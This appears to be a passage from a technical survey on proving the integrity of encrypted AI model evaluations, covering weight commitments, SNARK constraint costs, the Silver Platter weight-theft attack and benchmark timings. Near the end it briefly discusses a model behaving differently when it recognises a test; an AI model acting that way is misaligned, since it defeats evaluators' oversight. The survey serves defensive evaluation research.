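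But Walter also assumes that the client knows the function it wants computed. In a model test, the function includes the owner's secret weights, so the evaluator also needs a commitment to them. Neither vCCA nor IND-SA covers what the answers reveal. In both definitions, the attacker gets no decryption if the result would depend on which of the two messages the challenge contains, but an evaluator who publishes item marks gives the owner that kind of information.

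### The Silver Platter attack

A dishonest computation can also expose the model if a third party runs it. In *SONNI*, Sperling and Kulkarni (2025) consider a model provider that rents a server for the homomorphic computation. The provider encrypts the weights under its own key, and the client encrypts its data under another. The result is encrypted under both keys, so the provider and client must each contribute a partial decryption before the client can read it.

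In what Sperling and Kulkarni call the Silver Platter attack, the server returns encrypted weights instead of the result. The provider cannot see what the ciphertext contains, so it contributes its partial decryption as usual, and the client reads the weights. The server can repeat this until the client has the whole model. In a model test, an evaluator working with the hosting company could steal the weights this way without the owner noticing. An owner who runs the computation on its own machines avoids the problem.

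The SONNI defence reserves a few slots in each ciphertext for a check. The provider puts its own secret inputs in those slots, shuffles them among the client's data and adds a random function of the same form as the model. The server computes everything without knowing which slots hold the check inputs. The client then decrypts a masked version of the result and sends the provider a hash of the check values. If the hash matches the provider's own calculation, the provider releases the mask so the client can read the answer.

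Using 2 of 1,024 slots for checks takes up 0.2% of the ciphertext's capacity. Sperling and Kulkarni calculate that this leaves an attacker a chance of about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸ of stealing all 32,768 parameters of a model, one at a time, without detection. Small thefts are much easier. Even with 32 check slots, an attacker who takes 10 parameters at once has a 72% chance of success, and reducing that to below 0.1% required 512 slots, half the ciphertext. Losing ten weights out of billions would hardly matter to the owner of a language model, so a few check slots may be enough. However, Sperling and Kulkarni measured the overhead only in slots and gave no running times for the extra shuffling and masking.

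## What must be proved, and fixing the weights in advance

To rule out false scores and key-stealing replies, an evaluator needs an exact statement of what the owner must prove. Viand and colleagues' definition of maliciously secure verifiable FHE is a starting point. It assumes the owner can deviate from the protocol in any way, can submit unlimited replies, and learns the decrypted result of every reply that passes the check. Earlier definitions assumed the owner learned only whether a reply had passed.

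### Five algorithms and four properties

A verifiable FHE scheme consists of five algorithms:

- KeyGen takes the function f that the evaluator wants computed and produces a public key and a secret key.
- Enc encrypts a question x as c_x and produces a tag τ_x, which the evaluator needs for the later check.
- Eval is the owner's homomorphic computation. It turns c_x into an encrypted answer c_y and produces another tag, τ_y.
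- Verify takes c_y and both tags, and accepts or rejects.
- Dec decrypts c_y.

When a SNARK provides the check, τ_x is simply a copy of c_x, and τ_y is the proof. The scheme must have four properties:

- Correctness: an honestly computed c_y decrypts to f(x).
- Completeness: Verify accepts every honest reply.
- Soundness: a feasible attacker has only a negligible chance of getting Verify to accept a c_y that decrypts to anything other than f(x).
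- Security: the scheme passes the IND-CCA1 test, in which the attacker can now obtain decryptions only of ciphertexts that Verify accepts.

Viand and colleagues separate correctness from completeness so that their definition can also cover CKKS. For an approximate scheme, correctness only requires the decrypted answer to be within a small distance ε of f(x). Soundness needs the same tolerance, although they say nothing else has to change. As written, the soundness definition would count an honest CKKS reply of 3.125 as a successful forgery if the true answer were 3.

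### The gap that secret weights open

In this basic definition, f is public and includes any weights. For a secret model, Viand and colleagues give Eval the weights w as a private input, so the answer should be f(x, w). They also weaken soundness so that a reply counts as false only if no weights would produce it.

For many functions, requiring only that some weights produce the answer excludes nothing. In the example worked by hand earlier, the evaluator's question was (2, 3) and the model computed 2w₁ + 3w₂. The weights (−y, y) give the answer y for any y, so a Verify algorithm that accepted everything would count as sound.

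Viand and colleagues illustrate the problem with private database search. A server that has deleted certain Wikipedia articles can run an encrypted search correctly on the rest and give the client a valid proof that it did so, even though the result is censored.

### Closing the gap in three steps

The SNARK in their construction proves more than the weakened definition requires. The owner must know weights that turn the ciphertext c_x into exactly c_y. This first step stops an owner from encrypting an invented answer, as long as the weights have a sensible size.

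If the proof allows the weights to be any numbers modulo 256, the small example fails badly. The evaluator's ciphertexts were (50, 127) and (101, 245). Suppose the owner chooses the weights (80, 16):

80×(50, 127) + 16×(101, 245) = (5,616, 14,080), which is (240, 0) modulo 256.

This pair decrypts to the secret key, 7. The owner can find these weights by solving two linear equations, and its proof would be valid.

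The weights must therefore lie in a safe range, where decryption works for any question and any errors the evaluator might draw. Suppose the errors lie between −2 and 2. The honest weights (3, 2) gave a noise of 7, just under the limit of 8, only because the errors happened to be 1 and 2. Two errors of 2 would have produced a noise of 10. The evaluator needs larger parameters, such as q = 4,096 and t = 64, which raise the noise limit to 32. If each entry of the question is between 0 and 3, weights from 0 to 7 are then safe, because the noise is at most 28 and the answer at most 42.

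A real network also needs limits on the values between its layers. CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate, so engineers replace activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers) with polynomials that are accurate only over a chosen interval. Outside that interval, the polynomial's output quickly grows so large that it ruins the answer. Engineers usually choose the interval by running sample inputs. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, found that with intervals chosen this way, small changes to ordinary images could leave up to 47% of an image classifier's outputs unrecoverable. They instead calculate intervals that provably hold for every permitted input. An evaluator cannot do this calculation on secret weights, so the owner would have to do it and prove the result.

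Even with safe weights from 0 to 7, the owner can produce 34 different answers to the question (2, 3). The substitute weights (1, 3) are within that range, and their answer of 11 would pass.

The last step removes this freedom. Before the test, the owner registers a commitment C to the weights (3, 2), and every proof must show that the weights used in the computation open C. Only the answer 12 can then pass, because the binding property prevents an owner who used (1, 3) from opening C to those weights.

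The proof must establish that the owner knows the opening, not just that one exists. Some commitments hide their contents perfectly, so for any weights there is some random value that opens C to them. Such a commitment is binding only because nobody can find a second opening. The statement "C opens to (1, 3) for some r" would then be true whatever weights the owner committed to, and a proof system with ordinary soundness could accept it.

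Viand and colleagues use the term "input predicate" for conditions like these, meaning any yes-or-no property of the owner's private inputs. Since the owner can read its own weights, proving the predicates outside the encryption takes less computation than building the checks into f, where the owner would have to run them homomorphically. A property of the weights alone, such as their range, needs only one proof per commitment. The opening of C must be part of every proof because it ties each answer to the registered model.

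### The full relation

The proof must also cover the masking noise that hides the weights, which the owner adds in the form of a fresh encryption of zero. The owner then has to prove that it knows weights w, commitment randomness r and masking randomness u such that:

1. c_y = Eval(pk, M, c_x, w) + Zero(pk, u)
2. u ∈ U
3. w ∈ W
4. C = Commit(w; r)

M is the model's architecture, and pk contains the public key and the keys for ciphertext maintenance. Zero(pk, u) is the encryption of zero that the owner creates from u. U is the set of permitted masks, and W is the set of safe weights. Both sides know everything except w, r and u.

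Line 1 rules out invented answers and altered outputs. If the evaluator encrypts each question afresh, line 1 also prevents the owner from reusing an old reply, because the old proof refers to a different c_x. Lines 2 and 3 keep the noise within its limit, and line 4 rules out substitute models.

The mask has to be part of the proof because an owner could otherwise disguise a change to the answer as masking. In the original small scheme, for example, adding the pair (0, 16) raises the answer by 1. Masking also uses much of the noise limit. In the enlarged example, the computation can already produce noise of 28 when the limit is 31, and a good mask has to be many times larger than the noise it hides, so the evaluator would have to increase q again.

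### What stays hidden, and who can check

"Circuit privacy" in the FHE literature means that a reply looks just like a fresh encryption of the answer, so its noise reveals nothing about the computation. Viand and colleagues define a weaker property, server privacy, which means that the reply reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals. This definition assumes that the evaluator generates its keys and encrypts its questions honestly. The evaluator could prove that it did, but Viand and colleagues expect such proofs to require too much computation to be practical. An owner who relies on this definition therefore has to trust the evaluator to some extent. Neither property prevents an evaluator from learning about the model from the model's answers.

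The relation also makes the architecture public. To hide it, the owner could use a universal circuit, which takes a description of the function as another private input and evaluates it. Viand and colleagues consider this infeasible in most cases because it adds to the already high overhead of FHE and the proof. The owner would also have to commit to the description, since otherwise they could justify almost any answer by choosing an architecture that produces it.

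If Verify uses the secret key, only the evaluator can run it. This is called designated verification, and Viand and colleagues consider it natural for FHE because nobody else can read the result. In a model test, though, a regulator or the owner's competitors may also want to check the proof. With a publicly verifiable SNARK, anyone who has the ciphertexts, C and the proof can confirm that the registered model produced the replies. They would need a separate proof of decryption and marking to tell whether the evaluator marked the decrypted answers correctly.

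### Opening a commitment inside a proof

Line 4 can take a lot of computation to prove. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common approach, in which the prover recomputes the commitment inside the proof and shows that it equals C. If the commitment is a hash of the weights, the proof has to include every step of the hash function. An ordinary hash such as SHA-256 manipulates individual bits, which takes many equations to express. Poseidon and similar hash functions need far fewer, but they are newer and cryptographers have spent less time trying to break them.

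A hash tree helps if the proof uses only some of the weights, as when a model activates only a few of its parts for each word. The owner hashes the weights in blocks, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left, which serves as the commitment. With a million blocks, it takes about 20 further hashes to show that one block belongs to the tree. If the model uses all its weights, the prover has to hash the whole tree inside the proof.

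In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025) adapted the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 for zero-knowledge proofs and committed to its weight matrices with hashes. Proving one multiplication by a matrix of about 3.7 million weights took nearly 57 hours (204,138 seconds) on a workstation. The 64 proofs that process and hash the weights accounted for about 95% of that time.

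Wang suggests reusing those proofs for later inputs, but they also depend on a random number the system uses to check the multiplication. An owner who knows this number in advance can look for a wrong product that passes the check, so reuse could undermine soundness.

Polynomial commitments avoid hashing inside the proof. The weights become the coefficients of a polynomial, so (3, 2) becomes 3 + 2X. The owner commits to the polynomial and can later prove its value at any point without revealing the rest. Lycklama and colleagues use this to link C to the weights inside a proof:

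1. The owner fixes the weights that the proof will use.
2. The verifier picks a random point β.
3. The proof calculates the polynomial's value at β from the weights inside it.
4. Outside the proof, the owner shows what value the polynomial in C has at β.
5. The verifier checks that the two values match.

At β = 10, the registered weights (3, 2) give 3 + 20 = 23, while the substitute weights (1, 3) give 1 + 30 = 31. The two polynomials, 3 + 2β and 1 + 3β, agree only at β = 2, where both equal 7. Two different polynomials with n coefficients agree at most at n − 1 points. For a model with 7 billion weights and about 2²⁵⁵ possible values of β, the chance that a substitute passes is less than 2⁻²²⁰. The owner has to fix the weights before learning β, because otherwise it could choose a substitute that agrees at that point.

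The calculation inside the proof needs one multiplication and one addition per weight. Lycklama and colleagues arrange it as 3 + β(2 + β(…)), which avoids storing the powers of β separately. For GPT-2, an early language model, this arrangement reduced total proving time by 22% compared with the more obvious one.

Each value revealed this way leaks a little about the model. For example, anyone who sees that the polynomial equals 23 at β = 10 and 11 at β = 4 can work out both weights. Lycklama and colleagues found this kind of leak in several published systems. They say Anthropic's FlashProve, which proves the results of machine-learning models, deals with it by regularly replacing the model commitment. In a series of tests, the owner would also have to prove that the old and new commitments contain the same weights. Otherwise, the owner could change the model at each replacement.

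Artemis hides the polynomial's value w(β) with a random mask μ. The owner commits to μ, the verifier picks a random α along with β, and the owner reveals only μ + α·w(β). Multiplying by α prevents a dishonest owner from committing to a mask that contains the difference between the registered model and a substitute. The same commitment to the weights can then serve for any number of proofs.

Two older systems, LegoSNARK and Lunar, link C to a commitment that the SNARK itself makes to its witness. This adds a small, fixed amount to the proof size. But it requires the weights to appear together and in order inside the SNARK, and modern systems often rearrange the weights to save work.

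| Method | Work to open the commitment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hash | The whole hash, inside the proof | Very many equations |
| Proof-friendly hash | The whole hash, with fewer equations | Less tested, and still slow for large models |
| Hash tree | One path for each block used | No saving if the model uses every weight |
| LegoSNARK and Lunar | A separate proof linking two commitments | Needs a trusted setup and a fixed arrangement of weights |
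| Artemis | One multiplication and one addition per weight, plus one opening outside the proof | Needs a polynomial commitment that supports addition |

A trusted setup is a preparatory step that generates public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs, so the owner must not be able to run the setup alone.

### Quantised and re-encoded weights

The weights in an encrypted test are rarely the ones in the original model file. Models usually store weights as floating-point numbers, while proof systems and exact FHE schemes work with whole numbers. If the original weights are 0.74 and 0.52, the owner might multiply them by 4 and round, which gives (3, 2). A hash of the original file can't be used directly to check these new numbers, so the owner must commit to them separately and prove that the two commitments match. For simple rounding, this means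 proving that each new weight is within 0.5 of four times the old one. The owner only needs to do this once for all later tests.

Wang had to convert DeepSeek-V3's weights into 32-bit and 64-bit integers, which increased the model's size from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes, and approximated some extremely rare values that did not fit the new format. The proof linking the commitments would have to state exactly which approximations it allows, because a loose rule would let the owner change the model deliberately.

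Accurate rounding also does not guarantee that the converted network gives the same answers as the original. Small errors can accumulate from layer to layer, and replacing the activation functions changes the model further. Kern and colleagues calculate a guaranteed limit on how far a converted network's output can differ from the original's. Without such a limit, the owner could run both versions on public questions and report how often their answers differ.

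### Conan: commit, prove accuracy, then answer

Conan, which makes a server prove its model's accuracy, implements most of these steps. It combines secure multi-party computation with homomorphic encryption that supports only addition. Chen and colleagues assume that the server may be malicious but that the client follows the protocol.

The commitment uses authentication tags. The client holds a different secret number K for each weight x, and one secret number Δ that it uses for all the weights. The server holds the tag M = K + Δ·x. Suppose all calculations are modulo 101, with Δ = 10, K = 4 and x = 3, so that M = 34. To pretend that the weight is 1, the server would need the tag 14, which it can only guess because it doesn't know Δ. Conan uses a much larger modulus and aims for about a one in a trillion chance that cheating succeeds.

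Next, the server proves in zero knowledge that the committed model reaches the claimed accuracy on labelled examples chosen by the client. The client and server then use the same committed weights to compute answers to the client's private questions.

Chen and colleagues tested two small image classifiers, a 2-layer network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and a 7-layer network for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Committing to a model and checking its accuracy on a single test image took under 75 seconds for either network. Answering one private question over a simulated long-distance connection took 11.44 seconds for the digit model and 75.71 seconds for the photograph model. On a local network, Conan was about 17 and 67 times faster than Overdrive, a general-purpose system that also protects against a malicious client.

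An evaluator should save its secret questions for the private phase rather than use them in the accuracy check, because the server has to see the examples to construct the accuracy proof. The server has already committed to its model by then, so it cannot retrain that model on the questions, but it could train its next model on them.

The tags also differ from a short public commitment. The client must store a number for every weight, and it cannot use the tags to convince an outsider because anyone who knows Δ can forge them. Two evaluators cannot tell from their tags whether the server committed to the same model with both.

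Chen and colleagues argue that the method also works for transformers, the architecture behind language models, but they did not test one. Operations such as exponentials and division would each need thousands of gates in the part of the protocol that handles non-linear steps.

### Registering a model, and proofs about committed inputs

A public register solves the problem of several evaluators. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a publisher gives a trusted registrar the model's architecture and weights. The registrar checks the structure and the size of the numbers, makes a polynomial commitment to each weight matrix and publishes an identifier for the whole model. Each later proof refers to that identifier and to a fresh request number.

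The openings are small. Liang and colleagues' formula gives 992 bytes for a matrix of 512 by 2,048 weights, about a million in total. For the largest model they tested, which had 124 million parameters, registration took 632 seconds, proving the 12 main blocks for an input of 8 tokens (words or parts of words) took 1,093 seconds, and checking the proofs took 2.8 seconds.

The design hides nothing. The weights are public, and the verifier also sees many intermediate values. The proofs do not cover the first and last stages of the model or the choice of the next word, and they accept certain correction values without proof. The registrar confirms which whole-number version of the model it received, but does not prove that this version is equivalent to the original. For a secret model, the registrar would have to either see the weights in confidence or accept zero-knowledge proofs of their structure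 and range.

*Succinctly Verifiable Computation over Additively-Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2026) comes closer to what an encrypted test needs. It describes zero-knowledge proofs that a ciphertext is the result of computing a function on encrypted inputs and on private inputs that match earlier commitments. The small example fits this setting, with (2, 3) as the encrypted input and (3, 2) as the committed private input.

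The function can multiply the private inputs by each other any number of times but can never multiply two encrypted values. That allows a single linear layer but not a whole neural network. The size of the proof does not depend on the number of ciphertexts, but it grows in proportion to the number of separately committed inputs, which would be a problem for billions of weights. Checking the proof takes about as long as the homomorphic computation itself.

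### What the commitment leaves open

An owner can commit to a cautious model, pass the test with it and then sell a different one. The evaluator can reduce this risk by requiring the commercial service to use the same commitment C and checking some of the service's ordinary answers against C, perhaps with methods that need less computation than a full proof. An owner who releases the weights can reveal the commitment randomness too, so that anyone can recompute C. An owner who keeps the model private could show the weights and randomness to a regulator. A register of every commitment submitted for testing would expose an owner who tests dozens of variants and publishes only the best score.

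The same weights can give different answers if the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), the rule for choosing each next word, or access to tools such as a search engine changes. The owner can commit to the system prompt along with the weights, and the agreed function can include the rule for choosing words. If that rule involves chance, the evaluator can supply the random numbers in encrypted form, so the owner cannot pick favourable ones.

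Tools are harder, because a search engine cannot read an encrypted query. The evaluator could decrypt the model's query, run the search and encrypt the results as the next input. But the owner would then see that the model had called a tool, and this kind of reaction can leak information about the key. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to send the same number of follow-up messages for every question, whether or not they were needed.

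A model may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. The commitment helps here because the registered weights define the same function whether or not the input is encrypted. Although the owner can recognise an encrypted request as a test, the model cannot use the encryption as a cue. It can still respond differently to a question whose content looks like a test, and every proof would be valid. The evaluator's best response is to write questions that resemble ordinary requests and keep them secret, so that the owner cannot train the model to recognise them.

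## Proving encrypted operations with general-purpose proof systems

The condition c_y = Eval(pk, M, c_x, w) + Zero(pk, u) fits on one line, but a proof of it has to account for every step the owner performs on the ciphertexts. The most direct approach is to take a SNARK that works for any computation and describe the whole homomorphic computation to it. Viand and colleagues implemented this approach, which works as follows:

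1. Both sides translate the agreed computation into equations, called constraints. They do this once for each architecture.
2. If the proof system needs a trusted setup, the two sides run it together.
3. The owner runs the model on the encrypted questions and keeps every intermediate ciphertext.
4. The owner fills in the constraints with the numbers from those ciphertexts, the weights and the masking randomness. The private numbers among them form the witness.
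5. The owner computes a proof from the witness and sends it with the encrypted answers.
6. The evaluator checks the proof against its own copies of the encrypted questions, and decrypts the answers only if the proof is valid.

### One multiplication as a constraint

Viand and colleagues write the constraints as a rank-one constraint system (R1CS), one of the most common formats. All the values in the computation go into one list z, which begins with the constant 1. Every constraint has the form

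(a·z) × (b·z) = c·z,

where a, b and c are fixed lists of coefficients, and a·z means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Each constraint can therefore hold one multiplication of two sums.

In the earlier example, the owner multiplied 127, the second number of a ciphertext, by the weight 3. Here z = (1, 3, 127, 381). The list a = (0, 1, 0, 0) selects 3, b = (0, 0, 1, 0) selects 127, and c = (0, 0, 0, 1) selects 381, so the constraint is 3 × 127 = 381. The evaluator knows 127, while 3 and 381 are part of the witness. Another constraint covers 2 × 245 = 490. The addition doesn't need its own constraint, because later constraints can use the sum 381 + 490 directly.

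### Reductions and range proofs

The owner then reduced the sum, 871, modulo 256 to get 103. R1CS has no operation for this because the proof system does all its arithmetic modulo its own prime p, usually 254 bits long, and FHE uses different moduli. The owner therefore has to supply the quotient, 3, and the remainder, 103, and satisfy the constraint 871 = 256×3 + 103.

This constraint alone doesn't prevent cheating. Suppose p is 65,537, a small value for illustration, and the owner wants to return 119 instead of 103, which changes the decrypted answer from 12 to 13. The owner can claim a quotient of 4,099, because 256×4,099 + 119 = 1,049,463, which equals 871 modulo 65,537. The constraint holds in the proof system's arithmetic but is false for ordinary whole numbers.

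The owner must therefore also prove that the quotient and the remainder are small. In a simple range proof, the owner writes each number in binary, here 103 = 64 + 32 + 4 + 2 + 1, and adds the constraint d × (d − 1) = 0 for each digit d, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. With eight digits for the remainder and four for the quotient, the right-hand side cannot exceed 4,095, so it never wraps around p and only the true remainder satisfies the equation. This one reduction takes 13 constraints, compared with two for the multiplications.

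Rounding has to be handled the same way. To switch the number 103 from modulus 256 to modulus 64, for example, the owner divides it by 4 and rounds to 26. The proof has to show that 103 = 4×26 − 1 and that the remainder, −1, is within the range that rounding allows.

Giving FHE and the proof system the same modulus would avoid these problems, but Knabenhans and colleagues conclude that this is possible only for toy FHE schemes. A 254-bit q is above the 214-bit limit for N = 8,192, so even a shallow computation would need ciphertexts with 16,384 coefficients. A deep computation needs a q larger than p, and modulus switching changes q partway through while p stays fixed.

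### Two forms of a polynomial

Real ciphertexts are polynomials, and multiplying two polynomials with 8,192 coefficients term by term takes about 67 million multiplications. FHE software avoids this with the number-theoretic transform (NTT), a whole-number version of the fast Fourier transform. The NTT replaces a polynomial's N coefficients with its values at N points where X^N = −1. The software can then multiply two polynomials by multiplying their values at each point.

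With N = 2 and q = 13, the points are 5 and 8, since 25 and 64 both equal −1 modulo 13. At these points, 1 + 2X has the values 11 and 4, and 3 + X has the values 8 and 11. Multiplying the values at each point gives 88 and 44, which are 10 and 5 modulo 13. The polynomial 1 + 7X, found earlier by multiplying out, has the same values at 5 and 8.

In this form, a polynomial multiplication needs only N multiplication constraints plus the reductions. But rounding and checking the size of the noise require the coefficients, so the computation has to keep converting between the two forms. Each conversion takes many multiplications and additions, which the owner also has to prove.

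### Delaying the reductions

Viand and colleagues save range proofs by postponing reductions. Reducing once at the end gives the same remainder as reducing after every multiplication, provided the running product stays below p. If q has 60 bits, a product of four numbers has at most 240 bits and fits in a 254-bit field, but a fifth factor would overflow it. The number of factors that fit is log₂ p / log₂ q, rounded down, and Viand and colleagues put the saving at fourfold. (Knabenhans and colleagues print the formula with rounding up, which would give five.)

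The saving doubles to eightfold if q is the product of two 30-bit moduli. FHE software often splits q like this already, storing each number as its remainders modulo several smaller primes, because processors handle short numbers faster. Eight 30-bit numbers fit in the field, so each remainder needs reducing half as often. With two remainders to reduce, the number of reductions stays the same, but each takes about half as much work.

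These figures assume that the number of constraints a reduction needs depends only on the size of q, but postponing a reduction also makes its quotient longer. Dividing a 240-bit product by a 60-bit q gives a 180-bit quotient and a 60-bit remainder, so the range proofs cover 240 binary digits. Reducing after each of the three multiplications would mean checking 360. For a chain of multiplications, postponement therefore cuts the constraints by a factor nearer 1.5 than 4. It saves far more on sums of products, which make up most of a neural network's computation. A thousand products of 60-bit numbers add up to at most 130 bits, so one reduction covering 130 digits can replace a thousand covering 120 digits each.

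### The 2023 benchmark

Viand and colleagues timed the approach on three small circuits. They used BGV because it works on whole numbers and maintaining its ciphertexts takes the fewest steps other than addition and multiplication. Their ciphertexts used N = 8,192 and a 137-bit q, split into moduli of 45, 46 and 46 bits.

- The toy circuit multiplies two of the evaluator's ciphertexts and stops there.
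- The small circuit computes x·v + w, where x is encrypted and v and w are the owner's private numbers, and then masks the noise.
- The medium circuit computes (x − w)², switches the modulus and masks the noise.

The benchmark covers three general-purpose proof systems. Groth16 has tiny proofs that are very quick to check, but it needs a separate trusted setup for each circuit. Bulletproofs and Aurora need no trusted setup, and Aurora, like FHE, is also designed to resist quantum computers. For comparison, the benchmark includes Rinocchio, a proof system built for ring arithmetic, and attested hardware, in which a protected area of a processor runs the computation and signs a statement about the program. All times are in seconds, measured on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory.

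| Method | Step | Toy | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE without a check | Generate keys | 0.003 | 0.807 | 1.053 |
| | Compute | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| | Encrypt and decrypt | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Bulletproofs | Prove | 7,570 | 3,957 | 8,698 |
| | Verify | 552 | 278 | 576 |
| Aurora | Prove | 1,555 | 3,750 | 5,028 |
| | Verify | 33 | 79 | 106 |
| Groth16 | Set up | 199 | 479 | 642 |
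| | Prove | 196 | 473 | 634 |
| | Verify | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Rinocchio | Set up | 0.485 | 46.7 | 56.9 |
| | Prove | 0.320 | 305 | 443 |
| | Verify | 0.096 | 0.153 | 0.181 |
| Attested hardware | Compute and attest | 0.154 | 1.10 | 1.26 |

The integrity overhead is the time the homomorphic computation takes with an integrity check, divided by the time it takes without one. On the medium circuit, it was about 45,000 for Groth16, 360,000 for Aurora and 620,000 for Bulletproofs, compared with about 32,000 for Rinocchio and about 90 for attested hardware. Checking a Groth16 proof took the evaluator only 2 milliseconds, less time than encrypting the question and decrypting the answer.

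The toy circuit's size helps explain the proving times. Multiplying two pairs of polynomials takes four multiplications at each point, or 98,304 in total for 8,192 points and three moduli. The resulting triple contains 73,728 numbers to reduce. If the range proofs work digit by digit, each reduction requires checking about 92 digits. That adds up to nearly 7 million constraints, or about 70 per multiplication.

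Viand and colleagues leave two odd results unexplained. Bulletproofs took almost twice as long on the toy circuit as on the small one, while every other method was faster on the toy circuit. Viand and colleagues also give a Rinocchio time for the medium circuit, which includes modulus switching and therefore rounding, although they write that Rinocchio cannot handle rounding. Rinocchio's 443 seconds may therefore not be for the same statement that Groth16 proved in 634 seconds.

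A model test would need more than even the medium circuit. Viand and colleagues checked that the owner's numbers were valid, but none of the three circuits includes bootstrapping or opening a commitment to those numbers.

Groth16's setup also affects who can rely on the result. Viand and colleagues suggest that the client and server run it jointly, using a multi-party protocol that is secure even if one of them is malicious. That is enough for the evaluator, but a regulator who wants to check the proofs later would have to either take part in the setup or trust that the client and server did not collude. Because the setup is specific to the circuit, the parties would have to repeat it for every new architecture.

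Newer systems are much faster on suitable tasks. *BioZKFHE* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches an encrypted face against 10,000 to 40,000 encrypted templates in about 22 to 44 seconds, including the proofs. It uses a lattice-based proof system and divides the work into many small proofs that can be generated in parallel. But comparing faces is a much shallower computation than running a language model. The verifier also needs secret information that would let the prover forge proofs if the prover obtained it, so a committee must hold it jointly and check the proofs.

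### Tools, and the cost of bootstrapping

Writing millions of constraints by hand is impractical. Knabenhans and colleagues released two tools that generate them. zkOpenFHE extends the OpenFHE library, so a developer can keep an existing program and mark its inputs and outputs. It has three modes:

- The first runs the encrypted program normally, without a proof, for testing.
- The second generates the constraints, which the prover and verifier need to do only once.
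- The third runs the encrypted program and records the witness, which the built-in Groth16 prover or an external one can turn into a proof.

The other tool, circomlib-FHE, is a library of FHE operations written in Circom, a language for describing constraints. Researchers can use it to try different ways of expressing an operation and count the constraints in each, but Knabenhans and colleagues did not design it to prove complete applications.

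Proving one bootstrapping takes about 1.5 billion constraints in TFHE and about 2.6 billion in FHEW, which is more than typical proof systems can handle without running out of memory. A single NTT takes 179,728 constraints, compared with 16.3 million for key switching, which re-encrypts a ciphertext under a different key. But TFHE bootstrapping uses the NTT about 6,000 times, so the NTT accounts for 73% of the total.

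Knabenhans and colleagues also timed logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with 512 input features. The client supplied all the data, so there were no secret weights to protect, but Groth16 still slowed the server far more than attested hardware or authentication tags did. In 2023, Viand and colleagues called proving times of several minutes acceptable for high-value applications. A year later, Knabenhans and colleagues judged SNARKs "far from being practical for complex workloads" and advised developers to justify the honest-but-curious assumption or rely on trusted hardware for now.

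A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) would spare developers the translation. It proves that a processor ran a given program, so almost any existing FHE software could run on it unchanged. But the proof has to cover every machine instruction, including those that only move data. Knabenhans and colleagues call the performance prohibitive for even the simplest applications.

*PEEV*, by Ahmed, Gouert and Tsoutsos, also aims to spare developers from handling the cryptography themselves. Its compiler turns ordinary code into a BGV program and a matching set of constraints, which Rinocchio then proves. On a laptop, proving took at most 6.9 seconds for each of 26 small programs. For a dot product of 32 values, the encrypted computation took 1.3 seconds and the proof 3.3 seconds, so the total was only about 3.5 times the computation alone. However, the encryption uses polynomials with 16,384 coefficients,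 while Rinocchio uses polynomials with 2,048. PEEV also relinearises ciphertexts, which Rinocchio cannot prove. The proofs may therefore not cover everything the server does to the ciphertexts.

### Avoiding the transform

Since the NTT accounts for most of the constraints in bootstrapping, a more efficient way to prove it would help a great deal. In *Northstar* (Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues, 2026), the prover commits to a polynomial's coefficients and its values, and the verifier picks a random point at which to compare the two forms. This avoids proving the NTT's individual steps.

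In the example above, 1 + 7X has the values 10 at point 5 and 5 at point 8. If the random point is 2, the coefficients give 1 + 14 = 15, which is 2 modulo 13. The line through the two claimed values also gives 2, so the forms match. If the prover had claimed the values 10 and 6, the line would have given 1, exposing the error. As in Artemis, a false claim almost never passes if there are enough possible points.

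Northstar is an extension for STARKs, a family of proof systems that need no trusted setup and describe a computation as a table of successive states. Viand and colleagues had dismissed STARKs as a poor fit for FHE because ciphertexts are large and modular reduction is complicated to express. An earlier STARK-based system proved a TFHE bootstrapping, but Yeoh and colleagues say it took nearly half an hour, largely because it computed the NTT inside the proof. They report that Northstar is the first method to combine fast proving, fast checking and small proofs for TFHE bootstrapping.

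### Applying the approach to neural networks

A simpler kind of encryption can also reduce the number of constraints. *Privacy-Preserving Verifiable Neural Network Inference Service* (Riasi, Guajardo and Hoang, 2024) describes vPIN, which runs image classifiers using encryption that only supports adding encrypted numbers and multiplying them by unencrypted ones. These two operations are enough for the linear layers of a network. The server commits to its weights beforehand, then uses a SNARK called Spartan to prove that it applied them to the encrypted image.

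The ciphertexts in vPIN consist of points on an elliptic curve, whose coordinates are numbers modulo a prime. Riasi and colleagues generated a curve that uses the same prime as the proof system, which removes the need to prove reductions. Matching the moduli is impractical for FHE, but in vPIN it cuts the constraints for multiplying a point by a number from 76,834 to 3,464. The proof also checks random combinations of a layer's products instead of each product separately. For LeNet, an early image classifier with 61,706 parameters, this reduced the number of point multiplications from 652,040 to 7,508.

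Riasi and colleagues tested LeNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two image sets Chen and colleagues used to test Conan. The server had 48 processor cores and 256 GB of memory.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time | 10,699 s | 11,951 s |
| Checking time | 15.9 s | 18 s |
| Proof size | 2.3 MB | 2.6 MB |

The MNIST proof took almost three hours, three quarters of which went to one layer with 120 separate outputs. Riasi and colleagues estimate that the proof would have taken 219 days without the two techniques. Converting the network to whole-number arithmetic lowered its MNIST accuracy slightly, from 97.87% to 97.74%.

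In vPIN, the server learns neither the client's image nor the result, and the commitment stops it from changing the weights. Riasi and colleagues assume the client is honest and do not try to keep the model secret from it. The client must take part in the non-linear steps because the encryption cannot handle them. If the client decrypts a linear layer's output to do this and knows the layer's input, it can solve for the weights after enough queries. An owner with a secret model could not safely use vPIN in this form, even if a zkSNARK replaced the SNARK.

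*pvCNN* (2022) is closer to an encrypted model test. It splits the network in two, and the developer runs the first part on encrypted test inputs. A third party receives the decrypted intermediate result and runs the second part. Zero-knowledge proofs cover both parts and are tied to committed weights. As Riasi and colleagues note, the third party can infer something about the test data from the intermediate result, and it also sees the weights of the second part. The evaluator and the owner would both have to trust it with some of their secrets.

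## Proof systems built for the arithmetic of encryption

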